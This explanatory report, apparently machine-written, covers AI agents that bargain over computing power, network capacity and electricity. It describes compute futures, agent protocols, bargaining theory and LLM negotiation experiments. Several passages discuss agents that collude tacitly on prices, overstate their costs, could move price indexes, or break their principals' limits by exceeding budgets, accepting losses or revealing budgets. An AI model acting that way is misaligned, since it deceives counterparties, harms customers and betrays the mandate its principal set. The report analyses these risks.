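# AI agents that bargain over computing power, network capacity and electricity, and the risk that they collude

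## What is traded, who trades it and how much is already automated

Cloud companies rent out processors, telecoms carriers sell the use of their networks, and generators sell electricity. All three sell capacity for a period of time, and all three have begun to automate parts of the selling, though at very different speeds. A program may already set the asking price for a large battery's power over the next five minutes. Another may one day decide how much of a mobile network a factory gets for an afternoon, and at what price. Programs that bargain for different firms can strike bad deals or fail to reach one, and programs that compete with one another can keep prices high, whether or not anyone told them to.

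An *agent* here is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as offers or bids, for a firm or person, called its *principal*. The principal sets the agent's *mandate*, the limits on what it may offer, accept or disclose. An agent may run on a language model, on a bidding policy trained by trial and error, or on an optimiser, which calculates the best action from a list of prices and limits. A simple example is the tool on an auction website that raises a shopper's bid whenever somebody outbids her. The shopper is the principal, and her instruction to stop at 50 euros is the mandate.

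### Three goods that do not keep

| | Computing power | Network capacity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One hour of a particular processor, such as Nvidia's H100 | A data rate over a route or area for a set period, with a promised limit on delay | One megawatt-hour at a particular place and time |
| Typical sellers | Large cloud companies and specialist rental firms | Mobile operators and wholesale carriers | Generators and battery owners |
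| Long sales | Reserved or committed capacity, for months or years | Wholesale contracts, for months or years | Supply contracts, some for ten years or more |
| Short sales | On-demand and spot rental, by the hour or less | Network slices, where carriers offer them | Day-ahead auctions and five-minute markets |

Unused processor time cannot be saved and sold later. According to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, this distinguishes computing power from oil or copper, which a seller can store until the price improves. Electricity has long had the same problem. Grid batteries now shift some of it by a few hours, but a power station still cannot sell this morning's unused capacity tonight. Unused time on a radio channel cannot be recovered either.

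Once a machine or network is running, serving one more customer costs little until capacity runs out, so competing sellers with spare capacity have a reason to undercut each other. A gas plant saves fuel when it stands idle, which sets a minimum price its owner will accept. When capacity runs out, the price can jump. Demand for all three goods can also rise faster than anyone can build more capacity. A heatwave increases electricity use within hours, a stadium crowd uses up a mobile cell's capacity within minutes, and a developer may need thousands of processors at once for a new AI model.

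These markets tend to have few sellers. A small number of providers supply computing capacity, which concerns the US futures regulator, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). Many countries have only three or four national mobile networks. A region may have dozens of electricity generators, but when a power line into an area is full, buyers in that area depend on the few plants there.

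Electricity, computing power and network capacity differ in how interchangeable their units are. A megawatt-hour delivered at one place in one interval is the same whoever generated it. The value of an hour on an H100 depends on the region, on how many other processors it connects to, and on the terms of service. Network capacity is even less interchangeable, since a fast link between two cities is useless to a customer in a third. Agents can therefore trade electricity for a given place and interval on price alone, but for computing power and network capacity they also have to compare what each offer includes.

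### How each market works today

Electricity has the most formal market of the three. In Europe and in the organised markets of the United States, sellers submit offers and buyers submit bids a day ahead for each interval of the following day. The operator then *clears the market*, which means it matches supply with demand and sets the price and quantity. An auctioneer with ten crates of apples does the same by accepting the ten highest bids and charging every winner the lowest of them. Because actual demand differs from the forecast, the US markets clear again in real time, typically every five minutes. Australia's main market also clears every five minutes but has no binding day-ahead round.

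Suppose three plants can each supply 100 megawatts, and their owners ask $20, $35 and $90 per megawatt-hour. If demand is 150 megawatts, the first plant runs fully, the second supplies the remaining 50, and both earn $35, the price of the last offer accepted. If demand is 250, the operator needs all three plants, and all three earn $90. The third owner could then ask $300 and still sell, unless the market's rules cap the price. A seller that can raise the price on its own has *market power*. A full power line can also give nearby plants market power, because buyers there can't bring in more electricity from elsewhere.

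A firm can exercise market power on its own, whereas *explicit collusion* requires rivals to agree, through communication, to limit competition. Two bakers collude explicitly if they telephone each other and settle on a minimum price for a loaf. In *tacit collusion*, rivals keep prices up without any agreement because each expects the others to react to a price cut. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road can do this without their owners ever speaking, since each knows that the other would match a cut within the hour. In all three cases customers may pay a *supra-competitive price*, which is one above what competition would produce, and nobody can tell from the price alone which of the three caused it.

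Carriers sell each other fibre capacity, internet transit and roaming under wholesale contracts that people negotiate and that run for months or years. Networks have no equivalent of the electricity auction. A newer product, the *network slice*, is a share of a mobile network reserved for one service, with its own promised speed and delay. A broadcaster at a football match might want one to keep its cameras' upload steady while 50,000 spectators post videos. The technology allows a carrier to create a slice for a single event, but the commercial side has developed more slowly, and carriers that sell slices do so largely on terms fixed in advance.

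Computing power falls between the two. Its sellers offer it in four ways:

- on demand, at a posted rate and without commitment;
- as spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can usually take it back at short notice;
- as reserved capacity, held for one customer over a set period;
- under a commitment to buy a certain amount over a longer term.

Private two-party agreements appear to carry most of the economic value in the market for computing power, and their terms tend to stay secret. This is the preliminary understanding that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, gave in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, issued in August 2026. The CFTC also cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI computing stock installed by the end of 2025 yields services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion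 a year. The width of that range suggests how little people outside these contracts can say about the market.

### How far automation has gone

Software clears electricity markets and, in some places, does much of the bidding. Owners of grid batteries in Australia, for instance, use programs that revise their offers through the day. Bidding for a battery suits an agent well because the owner must choose in every interval whether to charge, discharge or wait, and each choice changes what the battery can do later. A person can set the limits and watch the results, but would struggle to recalculate the whole plan every five minutes.

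Automated bargaining is at an earlier stage in telecoms. Carriers have long used software to route traffic and balance load inside their own networks, but this doesn't involve bargaining with other firms. So far, agents have negotiated shares of mobile capacity in test networks.

People still do most of the negotiating over computing power, although renting it is automated. A customer's program can start a processor at the posted rate, run a job and release the machine without human involvement, and cloud companies use software to adjust their spot prices. These systems don't negotiate, because the customer's program can only accept or reject the rate. People still negotiate the large contracts. An agent that tried to take over that work would have no trustworthy public price against which to judge an offer, unlike an agent trading electricity. Several firms are now trying to supply one.

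### Rental indexes and the delayed futures

A rental index combines many observed prices for one type of processor into a single published figure. The start-up Silicon Data publishes daily indexes of on-demand rental rates for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In May 2026 CME Group (2026), the largest US operator of futures exchanges, announced that it would build futures on these indexes. In August, CME Group (2026) set 5 October as the launch date for two contracts, subject to regulatory review. One tracks rental rates for the H100 and the other for the newer B200, and each contract represents a month's rent of the chip.

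A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. These contracts settle in cash, so no processor changes hands. In an invented example, a start-up that will need one H100 for a month next spring buys a contract at an index level of $2.00 an hour. If the index is $2.60 at settlement, the contract pays the start-up 60 cents for each of the month's roughly 730 hours, or about $440, which offsets its higher rental cost. If the index falls to $1.50, the start-up loses about $365 on the contract but rents more cheaply. A cloud company would take the opposite side to protect its income. Traders could take positions up to three years ahead, according to 金融界's description of the design.

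CME faces competition from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which announced GPU futures with a firm called Ornn on 19 May, and Architect Financial Technologies, which announced an exchange for computing power and AI commodities nine days later, according to press releases listed by the law firm Willkie (2026). Chmiel (2026) reported in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that the three are building on different price benchmarks. If all three reach the market, an hour on the same chip could have several official prices.

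None of the three has reached it. In September Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time for its October launch. The regulator had told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and had extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). By late October it had received more than 100 responses to the request for comment (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). On 4 November CME agreed in a letter to another 60 days of review, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. On 11 November 金融界, relaying the Financial Times, reported that trading would start at the beginning of 2027 at the earliest. The regulator had not yet officially announced the extension.

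CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August that his contract faced a long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). However, 金融界 still listed Kalshi in November among the firms planning such a product. But the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that the United States cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for computing power (Mondaq, 2026, *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*).

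The regulator is concerned that providers could manipulate the index. US law lets an exchange list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and providers set some of the posted rates that go into published price series. The CFTC asked what would stop a provider from moving the settlement price by changing a posted rate, steering capacity towards or away from a trading venue that feeds the index, or making or refusing deals during the window when prices are sampled for the index. These are all ordinary business decisions that an agent in charge of a provider's prices would make many times a day, and an outsider could not easily tell an attempt to move the index from a response to demand.

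Andrawes Bahou, who heads a start-up called Compute Desk, told the regulator that indexes built on on-demand and short-term rentals were very likely to face manipulation, because those markets are small and thinly traded and moving their prices takes little money. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks the futures are useful in principle but warns that related companies can trade with each other in an illiquid market to create the appearance of demand. Both objections, reported by 金融界, are serious ones for a benchmark of on-demand rates. If private contracts carry most of the value, such a benchmark is based on the smaller part of the market, where prices are easier to move. The commercial ties also deserve attention, because the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the futures that settle against Silicon Data's indexes.

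The case for going ahead is that the present secrecy about prices also causes problems. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, said in CME's August announcement that two companies could pay wildly different prices for the same capacity without knowing who had the better deal. Lenders that accept GPUs as collateral also want a public price they can use to value them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued to the regulator that without a US market, buyers and sellers would look to scattered or offshore platforms for a price.

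With a credible index, a buyer's agent could reject an offer far above the going rate, and its principal could write a limit into its mandate, such as 5 per cent above the index. But rival sellers' agents would see the index too, and a price that everybody watches makes it easier to notice a competitor's cut and respond to it. The two petrol stations rely on this. How much it would matter here depends on details that are still open, above all how quickly the index updates and how much of each seller's pricing an observer could infer from it.

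### No common market for all three

A data centre uses all three goods, since it needs electricity to run its processors and a network to deliver the results. Its operator buys them separately, from different sellers and under contracts that start and end at different times. Agents for cloud, telecoms and electricity providers that bargain with one another in real time appear to exist only as a proposal. None of the markets described above includes a step at which they could do so. A system that allowed it would have to connect an electricity market that clears every five minutes with network contracts that run for months and processor deals whose prices the parties keep private.

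## How agents reach a deal, step by step

No operator runs such a system yet, so this example is invented. An electricity supplier has promised a data centre 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) at $60 per MWh. A heatwave pushes the wholesale price in that region to $400 per MWh, so the supplier must pay $4,000 for power that it sells for $600. In another region, power still costs $60 per MWh. If the computing provider in the data centre moves its jobs there for the afternoon, and the supplier delivers there under the same contract, the supplier avoids a loss of $3,400. The move costs the computing provider $800 in interrupted work and the carrier $600 in network capacity. The *surplus*, the total gain from a deal over no deal, is $3,400 − $800 − $600 = $2,000.

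### From first contact to payment

Two open standards cover parts of the process. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets an agent hand work to an agent that another firm built. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that its user authorised a purchase.

A2A is most useful for finding counterparties. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed web address that gives its name and skills and explains how to reach it and log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that the standard's first full version was frozen in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. The supplier's agent could read the cards of computing providers and carriers and shortlist the companies that offer to move jobs or reserve capacity. But the card is weak proof of identity because its digital signature is optional (*A2A agent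 cards*, specification.website). The card also describes what an agent can do, which may be more than its principal allows it to promise.

The *Agentic Payment Protocol* (AP2) was designed for shopping, but it deals directly with the mandate. In version 0.2, a user who won't be present at the purchase signs an *open mandate*, which sets limits and contains the cryptographic key of the agent that may use it. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a *closed mandate* for that purchase alone. The merchant then checks the purchase against the limits, and must use ordinary code rather than a language model to do so.

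In the example, the supplier could sign an open mandate to spend at most $3,400 on moving 10 MWh before six o'clock. That figure is its *reservation value*, the worst terms it would accept. If a seller has to check this ceiling, it learns the figure. By then the two have settled the price, but the seller will still know the figure in the next heatwave.

Neither standard covers the bargaining itself. The early *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but this refers to settling whether agents exchange text, files or structured data. A later edition has operations for sending messages, following or cancelling tasks and fetching cards, but none for making, countering or accepting an offer. Two firms can still put a price in a message, but they must first agree what each field means, how long an offer stands and which reply counts as acceptance. AP2 leaves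 bargaining to a separate commerce protocol, and its overview, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, treats the purchase details as already negotiated between the agent and merchant.

AP2 lets one buyer and one merchant make a firm commitment. The merchant signs the final terms, the buyer's agent signs a closed mandate tied to that exact text, and the merchant returns a receipt. But the supplier in the example has to buy from two sellers, and the data route is worthless to it if the computing provider backs out. AP2 describes no step for committing to both purchases or to neither.

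To carry out the deal, the computing provider moves its jobs, the carrier holds the route open and the supplier buys power in the cheaper region. In A2A, the agent that does the work also reports the task as completed. Meter readings in both regions could confirm the move, but neither A2A nor AP2 requires them. AP2 then handles the payment and issues receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. It doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the evidence, and neither standard requires signed records of the offers that led to the price.

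### Who gets the $2,000

Many different payments would leave all three firms better off. The supplier could pay the other two barely more than $1,400 in total and keep nearly all the surplus, or pay $3,399 and keep a dollar. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose. Write uᵢ for what party i gets with a deal and dᵢ for what it gets without one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that makes this product as large as possible:

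(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions at once. The parties waste nothing, and parties in identical positions gain equally. The deal also stays the same if a party measures its gain on a different scale, or if options that nobody would have chosen are removed.

When the parties divide money and value each extra dollar alike, the product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal. Gains of $1,000, $500 and $500 multiply to 250 million, while three gains of $667 multiply to about 296 million. The supplier therefore pays $3,400 − $667 = $2,733. The computing provider receives $800 + $667 = $1,467, and the carrier receives $600 + $667 = $1,267 (all rounded to the dollar). The carrier has the lowest cost but gains as much as the others because the deal fails without it. If a second carrier offered the route for $700, the first could hardly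 charge $1,267 unless both carriers had come to keep their prices high.

This split assumes that the agents know each other's true costs, but in practice they may have only each other's claims. Suppose the computing provider claims that its cost is $1,400 when it is really $800. The surplus then appears to be $1,400, so each agent's share is $467, and the provider receives $1,400 + $467 = $1,867. After subtracting its true cost of $800, it gains $1,067, which is $400 more than if it had reported that cost, and the other two agents each get $200 less. In general, an agent that overstates its cost gains an extra two-thirds of the overstatement, provided the deal still goes through.

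The other two agents have the same incentive. If each of the three misstates its figure by $700 in its own favor, the supplier claims a saving of only $2,700, while the computing provider and the carrier claim costs of $1,500 and $1,300. The claimed costs exceed the claimed saving by $100, so the agents reject a deal worth $2,000.

### What waiting is worth

Nash's rule does not account for time. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each has a *discount factor*, δ, between 0 and 1, which measures its patience. At δ = 0.9, a dollar received one round later is worth 90 cents now.

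Let x be the share that party 1 claims when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 claims when it proposes. Party 2 accepts party 1's proposal if the remainder, 1 − x, is worth at least as much as waiting a round to claim y. Party 1 has no reason to leave more than that, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

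The parties agree in the first round, since each can work out what a refusal would bring.

The formula is for two parties. When three must all agree and are patient enough, theory allows almost any division. To apply the formula here, suppose the carrier's price is fixed at $1,267, leaving the supplier and the computing provider to bargain over the other $1,333 of surplus. The supplier proposes first. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the supplier gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53 per cent. If the supplier is in a hurry because the price spike is costing it money, and its factor is 0.7, its share falls to 0.1 / 0.37, or 27 per cent.

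| Case | Supplier gains | Computing provider gains | Carrier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest figures, equal split | $667 | $667 | $667 |
| Computing provider overstates its cost by $600 | $467 | $1,067 | $467 |
| Carrier's price fixed, both others equally patient | $702 | $632 | $667 |
| Carrier's price fixed, supplier in a hurry (0.7 against 0.9) | $360 | $973 | $667 |
| Carrier's price fixed, computing provider in a hurry (0.7 against 0.9) | $1,081 | $252 | $667 |

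A firm can't easily change how much delay hurts it, but it can tell its agent to bargain as if delay did little harm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite older work on delegation which found that a principal often does better with a delegate who is less desperate to agree. A firm has limited control over a human delegate's preferences, but in theory it can choose an AI agent's freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that if every firm does this, they could start a race to the bottom that destroys surplus.

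*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested how language models respond to such settings in 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main experiments, both agents knew both discount factors.

Patience moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but not as far. When the seller's factor was 0.9 and the buyer's 0.4, the buyer should in theory have got about 13 per cent of the surplus, but the models playing the buyer got 40 per cent. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have got 91 per cent, but the models got 71. Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split to patience, but all the variables they analysed explained only about 15 per cent of the total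 variation between deals.

Pretending to be patient helped some agents and hurt others. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers if their instructions put it at 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers if their instructions understated it.

### Why private information can block a good deal

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve the problem of misstated costs. Their theorem concerns a seller with a private cost c and a buyer with a private value v. Each knows only the range in which the other's figure lies, and the ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. No rules can then do all four of these things:

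- bring about a trade whenever v is greater than c;
- make it in both parties' interest to report their figures honestly;
- leave neither party expecting to do worse than it would without taking part;
- work without money from outside.

A buyer with a high value can gain by claiming a low one, and a seller with a low cost can gain by claiming a high one, so the rules must reward both for honesty. On average, the two rewards add up to more than the gains from the trade.

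The loss can be large. Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $4,000. The best possible rules then allow a trade only when v exceeds c by at least $1,000, and they capture about 84 per cent of the available gains. In the load-shifting deal, with the carrier charging its known cost of $600, the move is worth $2,800 to the supplier and costs the computing provider $800, so the deal goes through. If the wholesale price had reached only $290, the supplier would have saved $2,300, or $1,700 after paying the carrier. The deal would still have made the firms $900 better off overall, but even the best rules would have blocked it because that gain is below $1,000.

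The problem shrinks as the parties learn more about each other. Anyone can look up the wholesale electricity price, but only the computing provider knows what an interrupted job costs it. If everybody knew that this cost was below $1,000 and that the supplier would save more than $2,000 after paying the carrier, both would always gain from a fixed price of $1,500. Liang and Xu studied an easier case, in which a profitable deal always existed, and their agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations in the main experiment. Agents may do much worse when they don't know whether a profitable deal exists.

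### Language models, trained policies and optimisers

No published experiment appears to compare language models, trained bidding policies and optimisers directly as bargainers, so the differences between them are mostly inferred from how they work. There is, however, good evidence on how language models fail.

Speed matters because some of these goods lose value quickly. In *Agentic Edge Intelligence*, a research agenda for agents that trade computing power and bandwidth, Lovén, Farahani and colleagues (2025) expect that such trades will often require decisions in under a second. Liang and Xu report that a round of bargaining between language models takes seconds, and their agents needed about three rounds on average. That is fast enough to move a job for an afternoon, but too slow for a car that bids for bandwidth in a traffic jam. A trained policy can answer in milliseconds because the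 slow training is already done. An optimiser may be as quick on a small problem but take minutes on one with many machines and routes.

Optimisers keep to explicit limits most reliably. The firm enters a limit as a constraint, and the program either finds a plan that satisfies it or reports that none exists. A trained policy learns from rewards and penalties, so it may break a limit in situations its training didn't cover. A language model gets the limit as an instruction, which it may misapply or ignore. Liang and Xu told their models to reject any loss-making deal, yet the weakest models, one from each company, accepted such deals in 19.2 per cent of negotiations overall. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the flagships. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before answering.

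Stronger models have broken limits too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. OpenAI's o3, one of the best bargainers, exceeded the buyer's budget in 2.7 per cent of cases. A firm can guard against this with a separate program that checks every deal before the agent signs. The check is simple when the mandate sets a fixed limit, such as "at least $800", and harder when the profit depends on uncertain demand.

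Language models can also be persuaded to overpay. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some sellers asked early what the buyer could spend. Many buyers told them, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language-model agents can state what the other side wants but don't reliably use that knowledge to get something in return for a concession. Opening offers also strongly influenced the outcome, which gives a counterparty reason to start with an extreme one.

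A trained policy does not reveal information in conversation, but it follows fixed patterns, so a rival that deals with it thousands of times could learn which sequence of offers makes it yield. A false cost claim or a manipulated price index leads an optimiser to solve the wrong problem. Firms can combine the three approaches, for example by using an optimiser to calculate the reservation value and a language model to negotiate, with a fixed check on the final terms.

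### Do stronger models win better terms?

When two models from the same company bargain, the stronger one usually gets the better deal. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations, with each model as the buyer in half of them. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the surplus, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, and held out longer before agreeing.

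Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models. They tested every pairing on 50 products at five buyer budgets, then compared prices for selected pairings across 39 negotiations that all of them had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, three weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to itself. Weaker buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 only 1 to 2 per cent more than it paid when buying from itself. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property probably dominates these figures.

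When models come from different companies, general capability is a poor guide to how well they bargain. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations among three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro took 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Qwen3-Max, also a highly capable model, kept only 27 per cent as a seller. These shares apply to particular versions under one set of instructions, and an update could change them. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before they delegate a negotiation.

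In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and concluded that better models did not negotiate better. Their two measures covered the timing and rigidity of offers, so a strong model could still make money at a weak one's expense.

The test closest to real trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and let agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged the goods traded in one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

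For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences were statistically significant, and the mean price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after the company controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The volunteers were colleagues and the company was testing its own products, so other markets may show different results.

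The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. A firm would have better records than someone selling an old bicycle, but it could also miss the loss. In the load-shifting deal, a supplier that paid $3,200 instead of $2,733 would still record a saving of $200.

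## Negotiation experiments in mobile networks

Agents that negotiate over how to divide a mobile cell's capacity are limited in what they can agree to, because the cell can carry only so much data and a service with too small a share can fail within milliseconds. Researchers have tested such agents since 2025, mostly in simulation and twice on working 5G test networks, to prepare for 6G, the planned next generation of mobile technology.

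### Two services and one cell

In most of the experiments, one agent represents a high-volume service such as video, and another represents a delay-critical one such as the remote control of machines. The two agents divide a cell's radio capacity and the computing power of nearby servers. If a service gets too little of either, its data queues up and its delay rises. Extra capacity uses more electricity, so the experiments also measure how much energy the agents save.

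Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, gave two agents 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of processor capacity to divide. The high-volume service carried about 90 megabits per second (Mbps) and had to keep its delay under 50 milliseconds. The delay-critical one carried 40 Mbps, with bursts of half as much again, and had a limit of 10 milliseconds. A negotiation lasted at most five rounds, each with the same steps:

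1. Each agent proposes an amount of bandwidth and processor capacity for its own service.
2. It tests the proposal in a *digital twin*, a simulation of the network that predicts delay and power use.
3. If the two shares fit within the total and both services do well enough, the deal stands.
4. If not, a program tells each agent what to do next. An agent whose delay is over the limit asks for more. Otherwise it gives way if the shares don't fit or the other service is over its limit, and saves energy if neither is the case.

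The last step builds cooperation into the experiment. A department might make this kind of concession when another department of the same company is in trouble, but a rival firm would want to be paid for it.

### How Agoran works

Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, built a fuller marketplace, in which customers describe what they need in plain language. Each customer's agent turns the request into limits, such as a minimum data rate, a maximum delay and a budget. An optimiser then searches for ways to divide bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage among three services. It starts with 60 candidate allocations, improves them over 80 generations by recombining and altering them, and discards any that break a customer's limits.

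This typically leaves 20 to 40 allocations that are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that none can be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The optimiser passes three of them to the agents as offers. Each agent names the one it prefers and gives a reason, a mediator recommends one, and the network applies an offer once all parties have accepted it.

Three further parts, named after the branches of government, support the agents:

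- The legislative part looks up regulations and contracts. On 50 questions from US spectrum manuals, a small language model answered 8 per cent correctly from memory and all of them when it could search the text.
- The executive part answers questions about the current state of the network. It was less reliable, and the best model scored 3.6 out of 5.
- The judicial part uses a language model to look for hostile or manipulative messages. It can warn an agent, fine it or give it credit. A fine temporarily reduces the agent's influence in the negotiation, so no money changes hands.

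A separate *trust score*, which uses fixed rules, checks each agent's choice and the reason it gives:

T = 0.15 × S + 0.85 × C

S gives equal weight to whether the agent chose a valid offer, whether the offer suits the agent's stated aims and whether it matches the mediator's recommendation. C measures the quality of the agent's explanation, with 80 per cent based on accurate figures and the rest on logic and wording, including the use of words like "because".

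Numerical accuracy makes up 68 per cent of the trust score. The figures it covers describe network performance, which the system can look up. The system cannot check a customer's claim about how much capacity it needs, and a firm would have most to gain from lying about that. Agreement with the mediator counts for only 5 per cent, but in the paper's example the mediator takes its instructions from the network's side, so a customer's agent that holds out for better terms loses a little trust.

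Chatzistefanidis and colleagues tested the judicial part on agents with assigned personalities. Hostile agents that received warnings ended about 20 per cent closer to the group's position than those that received none. In the harder of two detection tests, the model caught 230 of 270 hostile messages and wrongly flagged 12 of 180 from agents that were merely disagreeable. The tests covered warnings but not fines or credits, and they provide little evidence about rivals that lie politely.

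### What the 5G test showed

The test network was a single 5G cell with a peak rate of 133.7 Mbps and three connected devices. Each device stood for an invented customer: an airport lounge that showed video, a factory that controlled robots and a city that collected sensor readings. The researchers recreated changing signal quality from recordings of moving vehicles. The signal was good at first, then faded badly. It recovered after an agreed shutdown to save energy, and the lounge and factory swapped needs. The lounge now wanted low delay for e-sports, while the factory wanted to upload large files. The agents agreed within one round in every phase.

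Compared with a static plan, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues report 37 per cent more throughput, 73 per cent less delay and 8.3 per cent less use of radio capacity. Each figure describes something narrower than it seems to:

- The delay figure is for the lounge, whose delay fell from 5.7 to 1.5 milliseconds when it became the delay-critical customer. The static plan still treated it as a video service. The factory already had a delay of 1.5 milliseconds in the first phase, when it was the one that needed it.
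- The abstract credits the 37 per cent to high-volume services, while the detailed results give 66 per cent for the factory, which went from 35 to 58 Mbps after the swap. The cell as a whole carried almost the same amount, since the agreed rates add up to 133 Mbps in the first phase and 134 in the last.
- The capacity saving is for the factory alone. It used 24 per cent less in quiet periods and 16 per cent more in busy ones.

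The comparison shows that a plan that adapts to customers' changing needs beats one that doesn't. It can't show whether negotiation or language models contributed anything. To test that, the researchers would have had to rerun the same optimiser whenever needs changed and use a fixed rule to pick the offer.

In the first phase, such a rule would have done just as well. The three offers had the same total data rate and the same total delay, and their costs ranged only from €197 to €204. The agents chose the offer with the lowest power use, which the mediator's instructions favoured, and one line of code could have made the same choice. The agents also had little capacity to compete for, because the customers' minimum rates totalled 85 Mbps in a cell that could carry 133.7 Mbps.

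*Symbiotic Agents* (2025) includes a stronger baseline, though for a different task, which was to hold a service at 20 Mbps while vehicles drove through areas of poor coverage. A conventional controller carefully tuned by an engineer performed as well as a controller tuned by a language model. Language models without a controller did poorly.

In the same work, agents bargained over a data rate. One tenant of the network wanted 10 Mbps and another wanted 90, and they settled on the mediator's figure of 54. Negotiations took two to five rounds, or 10 to 48 seconds. Before the talks, an optimiser turned the tenants' demands into a narrow range, and an agent had to justify any bid outside it. Without that range, the agents agreed on a rate that was not optimal. The range depends on what the tenants say they want, so a tenant could raise it by claiming to want more.

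Agoran's agents can be faster. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues trained three small models on 100 negotiations by GPT-4.1. In a separate benchmark, these models reached agreement in 1.3 to 5.2 seconds. The fastest had the lowest trust score of the eight models tested, 2.05 out of 5, compared with 4.83 for GPT-4.1. The slowest of the three scored 3.94. GPT-4.1 produced the published transcript from the live network, so the small models' speeds and the results on the 5G cell come from different systems.

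### Why an average is a poor promise

Suppose an agent simulates a proposed share 100 times, and the delay is 6 milliseconds in 95 runs and 30 milliseconds in the other five. The average is 7.2 milliseconds, so an agent that uses only averages will promise to keep the delay under 10 milliseconds and break that promise one time in twenty.

Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, replace the average with a measure from finance, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). It is the average of the worst outcomes alone:

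CVaR = average of L, counting only cases where L is greater than V

L is the delay, and V is a threshold that the delay exceeds only in a chosen small share of cases. If that share is 5 per cent, the CVaR in the example is 30 milliseconds. By that measure, the agent needs more capacity before it can promise a delay of 10 milliseconds. For the delay-critical service, the researchers set the share at one case in 100,000.

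The agent has two more safeguards. It aims for a delay of 8 milliseconds instead of 10, and it increases the measured risk when the simulated delays vary widely. Its confidence in a prediction is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the average. When this falls below 0.9, the agent divides the CVaR by it, so a confidence of 0.5 doubles the measured risk.

In 200 simulated negotiations, the agent that used averages broke the 10-millisecond guarantee 11 times, while the cautious agent never did. However, the cautious agent saved less energy, mostly between 2 and 15 per cent, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for the agent that used averages.

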